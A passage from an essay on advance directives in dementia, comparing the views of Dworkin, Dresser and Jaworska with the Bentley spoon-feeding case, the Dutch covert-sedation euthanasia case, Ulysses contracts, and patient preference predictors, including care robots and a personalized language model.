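Rebecca Dresser, also a lawyer, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should give Margo the antibiotics. Dresser argued that Margo enjoys her life and would be harmed by losing it, but no longer cares about the values in the document. She also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. People who write such documents often know little about life with dementia. Margo can no longer reconsider what she wrote, whereas a patient who refuses surgery today can still ask questions and change her mind.

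Dresser also questioned whether Margo is still the person who signed the document. In *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, Wijsbek and Nys (2022) accept that someone with severe dementia may have lost most of the memories and abilities that made her the person she was. But they argue that she is still the same human being, and that this is the human being she was worried about when she wrote her instructions. That seems right, because the woman Anna's daughter visits is still her mother.

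Wijsbek and Nys are less worried than Dresser that people don't know what dementia will be like. People can learn about it from relatives who have it, and some dread losing their minds even if they would be content afterwards. Wijsbek and Nys reject the comparison with people who adapt to using a wheelchair. Those people reassess their lives and form new values, but someone with severe dementia can't, so on their view she has lost her old values without revoking them.

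This is a good reply to the claim that Margo has changed her mind. It doesn't answer Dresser's main point, because Margo can be harmed without having formed a new opinion about her life.

If only present experience counts, as Dresser believes, a care home could feed sausages to a woman who was a vegetarian for 60 years, provided she liked them. Many people would think this wronged her, even if she asked for more.

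### Jaworska and the capacity to value

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued, against Dworkin, that a person can value something without grasping her whole life. It is enough that she thinks it is worth wanting, would consider it a mistake to stop caring about it, and ties it to her sense of her own worth. One of Jaworska's examples was a man with Alzheimer's who took pride in helping with a psychologist's research and looked down on the pastimes at his day centre. He couldn't have planned the research, but he plainly cared about it.

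Jaworska concluded that such a person still has critical interests and some autonomy. He may need other people to work out how to put his values into practice, much as Ruth needs a robotic arm to lift a spoon. Their job is to help him act on what he values today, even if it differs from what he valued ten years ago.

It is hard to tell what someone values when they cannot say it. If Anna pushes away a flannel, she may care about her privacy or she may be cold. Jaworska's argument also applies only to people who can still value something, and many who refuse by closing their mouths may have lost that ability. A carer can look for signs such as pride, shame or persistence. If Anna lets women wash her but always covers herself when a man comes in, that looks more like modesty than dislike of cold water.

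All three theories allow a person's past wishes to override her present ones, or the reverse. They give less guidance on how much evidence is needed before anyone acts, which mattered a great deal in court.

### Mrs Bentley and the spoon

Margot Bentley had been a nurse who looked after people with advanced Alzheimer's. In 1991, she signed a statement asking to be allowed to die if she became extremely disabled with no reasonable expectation of recovery. It listed "no nourishment or liquids" and asked for euthanasia if she could no longer recognise her family. By the time her case reached the courts in British Columbia, she was in the last stage of the disease herself. She hadn't spoken since 2010 and spent most of the day slumped with her eyes closed.

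Staff at her care home placed a spoon or glass on her lower lip. If she opened her mouth, they gave her the food or drink and she swallowed it. If she kept it closed, they tried again and stopped after a couple of attempts. Her family asked the court to forbid this, knowing that she would then die within weeks.

The trial judge refused in 2014. British Columbia law presumes that adults can decide about their care until someone shows otherwise. He found that the family had not shown that Mrs Bentley was incapable of deciding whether to eat, or that she opened her mouth only by reflex. He gave weight to the fact that she preferred certain flavours and ate different amounts at different times. He therefore found that she was consenting through her behaviour.

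He also gave reasons for his refusal that would apply even if she lacked capacity. The 1991 statement was unclear, and "no nourishment or liquids" probably meant no artificial feeding. The family had found a second statement that rejected tube feeding but appeared to allow ordinary food. Spoon-feeding was personal care, not health care, and he could find no law that let earlier wishes or a substitute decision-maker end personal care she needed to stay alive.

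The family appealed only on whether touching her lip with the spoon was battery. In *Bentley v. Maplewood Seniors Care Society* (2015), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia held that it wasn't. The judges thought it artificial to separate the offer from the feeding, and relied on the fact that staff went no further when her mouth stayed shut. They said courts will try to follow a patient's wishes in the "here and now", even against earlier instructions.

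The courts decided that opening her mouth was consent to being fed. They did not have to decide what would happen if staff pushed food past closed lips, because nobody was doing that. The health authority's lawyer said that staff would respect a closed mouth and would not use a feeding tube, so the court did not decide the questions about tubes.

The weak point is that the family had to prove her open mouth was a reflex, even though an open mouth may be a late sign of dementia, as described earlier. Her preference for certain flavours is better evidence, but limited. If she opened her mouth for nine of ten spoonfuls of custard and two of ten spoonfuls of spinach, she could clearly tell them apart and liked custard more, but that wouldn't show she understood that eating kept her alive.

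Dresser would probably agree with the result, since Mrs Bentley seemed to get something from her food and showed no sign of wanting to stop. Dworkin would give her 1991 wishes much more weight, but he would still need to know what they were. Jaworska's argument hardly applies, because it is about what a person values, and liking custard isn't the same as valuing it.

### The sedative in the coffee

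In the Netherlands, a doctor may end a patient's life on request if the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement and the doctor meets several other conditions. A written directive can replace a spoken request once the patient can no longer express her will. Doctors reported 947 euthanasia cases involving dementia between 2012 and 2019, and only 14 relied on a written directive (Buijsen, 2022, *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*).

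One case, in 2016, concerned a woman of 74 whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent 12 years in a nursing home with dementia. Mrs Cornel wrote that she wanted euthanasia instead when she could no longer live at home with her husband. In a later version, she changed this to "when I deem the time is right". After she entered a home, she cried, roamed the corridors at night looking for her husband, and said about 20 times a day that she wanted to die. But the doctor asked three times whether to help her die, and Mrs Cornel never said yes. Once she answered that this would be going too far.

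The doctor consulted two independent physicians and the family. She then put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her, so that she wouldn't panic or resist. Accounts of what happened next differ in emphasis. According to Buijsen, Mrs Cornel drew back when the doctor inserted the drip and later tried to sit up, and her family helped to hold her down while the doctor gave the rest of the drug. Wijsbek and Nys write that her son-in-law gently laid her back. The doctor reported physical resistance at the time but took the movement for a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

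Five bodies considered the case.

| Body | Her behaviour and present wishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | The doctor should have stopped to consider whether the movements were an objection, and not continued once the family had to hold her | Due care not met |
| Regional disciplinary board | Nobody could now determine what the movement meant, but the doctor should have tried to discuss her plan with the patient | Reprimand |
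| Central disciplinary board | Agreed with the regional board's criticisms | Reduced to a warning |
| District Court, 2019 | The doctor had no duty to ask so impaired a patient whether she wanted to live or die | Acquittal |
| Supreme Court, 2020 | Behaviour can sometimes prevent a doctor from acting on a written request | District Court's ruling upheld, disciplinary decision set aside |

According to the Dutch Supreme Court's summary, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020), a doctor can't act on a written request for euthanasia if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition differs from the one she described in it. The court did not hold that doctors may ignore resistance, but it does allow them to give medication beforehand because the patient may behave irrationally or unpredictably. The summary contains no finding on what Mrs Cornel's own movement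 meant. The ruling gave guidance for future cases and had no legal consequences for the parties.

The Euthanasiecommissie's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, an insert to the review committees' code, then gave doctors guidance. If a patient objects while she can still express her will, she may have withdrawn her request, and euthanasia can't go ahead. If she objects after losing that ability, her behaviour no longer counts as a withdrawal, but it is still evidence about her present condition and whether she is suffering unbearably. The doctor may still have to stop because of what the objection shows about her condition, but in the terms used earlier, the objection is information and not a binding stop.

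That leaves the doctor with a lot to interpret, and the sedative makes it harder. The sedative may well spare a confused person a terrifying few minutes, but it also makes it easy to call her movements reflexes. Anyone who uses it should first look for objections while she is awake.

Asscher and van de Vathorst think that an advance directive should morally prevail even if the patient isn't noticeably suffering (*First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, 2019). Their view is close to Dworkin's, that a person may reasonably want to keep her life story from ending in a way she would have hated. Dutch law doesn't go that far, because it requires both the earlier request and the patient's present suffering to support euthanasia.

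On Dresser's approach, the doctor was not clearly wrong, since Mrs Cornel's present life seems to have been miserable, but her answer that euthanasia was going too far would carry more weight. On Jaworska's approach, it matters that Mrs Cornel may still have valued being a teacher. She had worked with young children, and in the home she gave the other residents tasks and was upset when they disobeyed. If she did still value teaching, staff had a reason to find her something like it to do, whatever they made of her written request.

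Practice among Dutch doctors varies. In *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, Coers, Ronde and colleagues (2026) report on 29 interviews about 14 real cases, seven of which ended in euthanasia. One doctor had agreed with the family to stop at once if the patient resisted. Another thought mixing a sedative into the coffee was more responsible than restraining someone. In one case, a doctor refused a request partly because the patient could still dance, but his wife described falls and nights of anguished shouting. The interviews date from 2020, and the patient had entirely lost capacity in only two of the seven euthanasia cases. The interviews can't show how common any of these practices is, but they suggest that a written directive alone rarely determined the doctor's decision.

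### Instructions to ignore a later refusal

Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told the sailors to ignore him if he begged for release. In a Ulysses contract, someone similarly asks others to override a refusal she expects to make later. Psychiatrists discuss these contracts mainly for people with bipolar disorder. During a manic episode, a man may refuse treatment he would want when well, so he asks his doctors in advance to treat him anyway.

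*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel et al., 2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in the UK with the condition, 82% of whom endorsed such directives. Most supporters said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share may be lower.

Mania usually passes, and the man can then say whether he is grateful and change the agreement if he isn't. Anna won't recover from dementia, so she will never be able to tell her carers whether they were right to keep feeding her. Without this main check, a Ulysses contract is much harder to defend in dementia.

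Mrs Cornel's directive had a clause with a similar purpose. By signing the standard form, she accepted that a doctor might act on her request even though she might have changed her mind. The clause shows that she had considered the risk, but accepting it isn't quite the same as asking someone to hold her down.

English law gives such an instruction limited force. An adult with capacity can make a binding advance decision to refuse medical treatment, but she can't use one to demand treatment. If Anna wrote "feed me even if I resist", her carers would have to consider it as a written statement of her wishes, but they would still need to meet the legal conditions for restraining her.

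Suppose Ruth worries about delirium, a sudden confusion that often comes with an infection. She tells her care robot to keep her oxygen mask on if she refuses it while delirious. But she can change her mind whenever she has capacity, so each time she refuses, the robot would need to determine whether she is delirious.

Suppose Ruth refuses the mask 200 times over a long illness, ten of them while delirious, and the system identifies her state correctly 90% of the time. It would override nine of the ten delirious refusals, but also 19 of the 190 she made with a clear mind. About two-thirds of its overrides would break the agreement it was supposed to carry out.

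A nurse can make the same mistake, but she can talk to Ruth, look for an infection and ask a colleague. The system should therefore pass the instruction to the nurse and leave the mask off, or hold it nearby, until she comes. If Ruth could be seriously harmed before anyone arrived, she needs a person close by more than a stricter contract.

Some instructions resemble Ulysses contracts but only explain how to interpret a signal. If Ruth says, "My finger jerks when I cough, so ignore a press that comes with a cough," her instruction helps prevent false alarms. The arm can follow it as long as she has another way to stop the arm. These instructions can also go out of date. Anna may once have turned to the window only to watch birds, but five years later she may do it because she has had enough.

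### What someone could write about machines

Bennett and colleagues point out that advance care planning has rarely addressed assistive technology. They quote the legal scholar Karen Eltis, who thinks people can and should make decisions about this technology when they are diagnosed. Doing so would have let Anna say whether she minded a camera in her bedroom, who could see the pictures, and whether she preferred a robot or a person to wash her.

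Her answers would be most useful if they included her reasons. If she says only "No robots", her carers have to guess whether that includes a bed that turns her automatically. They would learn much more from "I don't want a machine to touch my face, because I had an accident at work". The doctors in Coers and colleagues' study likewise found a personal account more helpful than a standard form.

These instructions have the weakness Dresser identified. Anna may write about a feeding arm without ever having seen one, and the arm her care home eventually buys may not exist yet. One doctor in the Dutch interviews had seen people who dreaded moving to a nursing home thrive there after a few months. Some people who dread robots may also come to like them. It makes sense for Anna to try a machine before deciding, and for someone to go over her instructions with her each year while she can still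 revise them.

When an earlier wish conflicts with a present signal, the carer should weigh what the person would lose by following each one. Suppose Anna wrote that she wanted a robotic arm to feed her, and she now turns away from it. Her earlier wish gives the carer good reason to offer the arm first, but little reason to continue after she turns away, because she loses little if the carer feeds her by hand instead.

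The opposite case is harder. Suppose Anna once wrote "never let a machine feed me" but now opens her mouth for the arm. The Bentley judgment would suggest that she consents, but nobody in that case proposed a different way to feed Mrs Bentley. Anna's carer can respect the earlier refusal by feeding her by hand, so the carer should usually put the arm away. If Anna then cries whenever people feed her and is calm with the arm, that would be a good reason to reconsider.

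### Predicting what a patient would choose

Most people leave no instructions, so relatives often have to guess what they would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that asked patients what they would choose in imagined medical situations and asked their relatives or other surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

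Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014 that a computer might do better. Their patient preference predictor would draw on a large survey of which treatments people want in different situations, and how their answers vary with age, sex, religion and other characteristics. Doctors would enter a patient's details, and the predictor would estimate how likely she would be to want the treatment.

A predictor with a high score could have the same weakness as a detector that never reports a refusal. If 80% of people would want antibiotics for pneumonia, a predictor that always answers "yes" is right more often than the average relative but wrong about every patient who would refuse. Such a system puts people with unusual wishes at the most risk, and they may also be the ones whose relatives know something that no survey would reveal.

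Critics also object that it is disrespectful to decide for someone based on what similar people want. Even if most women of Anna's age and religion would accept a feeding tube, that isn't her reason for accepting one. Defenders reply that relatives already rely on generalisations and sometimes on their own preferences, and that many patients may care more about getting the treatment they want than about how someone worked it out. This reply is reasonable when there is no better evidence about the patient, but much weaker if she has said or shown what she wants.

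In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) try to meet the objection by proposing a language model trained further on material about one person, such as her emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment choices. The model could then base a prediction on her own values instead of on people like her. They argue that such a system is feasible and desirable, but they don't test one on patients.

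A model trained on Anna's letters would be biased towards her past, because she stopped writing when her dementia got worse. It might imitate her 2015 writing very well but contain nothing about her present behaviour, such as turning towards the window. Its designers would in effect have sided with Dworkin, perhaps without meaning to. They could add records of her recent behaviour, but those would mostly be carers' interpretations, with the errors described earlier.

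A survey-based predictor gives a number, while a language model can write a fluent, moving paragraph in Anna's own style about why she would want to keep eating. Her daughter might find that paragraph much more convincing than its accuracy justifies. People also write differently to different readers, so Anna may have told her employer that she was fine with new technology and told her sister that she hated it.

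### Can a prediction outrank a head turn?

A prediction can help an arm estimate whether Anna is refusing. In the earlier example, she refused one spoonful in ten, and an alarm meant a 49% chance of refusal. Suppose the prediction takes into account that the spoon holds her favourite pudding, which she refuses only one time in 50. After an alarm, the chance of refusal is then about 15%. That is still above the 5% threshold for stopping, so the arm should stop. It could continue after an alarm only if the predicted chance of refusal beforehand were below about one in 160, and few predictions about appetite justify that much confidence.

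A perfect predictor might show that Anna would have wanted this lunch when she was competent, but she may still be refusing it now. Dworkin and Dresser disagree about which of these facts should prevail, and better data can't settle that disagreement.

Dworkin's argument from autonomy doesn't do much to support using the predictor either. It gives authority to a decision that Margo made, but Anna never made the decision that the predictor estimates. His argument from critical interests could support using the prediction, but only if someone can show that the lunch matters to Anna's life as a whole. That might be possible for a treatment that kept her alive until her granddaughter's wedding, but it is hard to imagine for a lunch of mashed potato.

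Predictions of what a person would want are most useful when the person is giving no signal that a prediction could override. If Anna is unconscious after a stroke, her doctors can't ask her about an operation, and a well-tested predictor might reasonably inform her family's decision. It should show them the evidence it relied on, so that her daughter can correct it if, for example, it took Anna's joking emails about hospitals seriously.

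If Anna is awake and pushing something away, a prediction may give a carer a reason to reconsider what she is objecting to. Suppose she refuses a tablet, and the model's output shows that she took it willingly for 20 years and disliked only the chalky kind. The nurse can bring a coated one. If Anna pushes that away too, the nurse learns that the chalkiness wasn't the problem.
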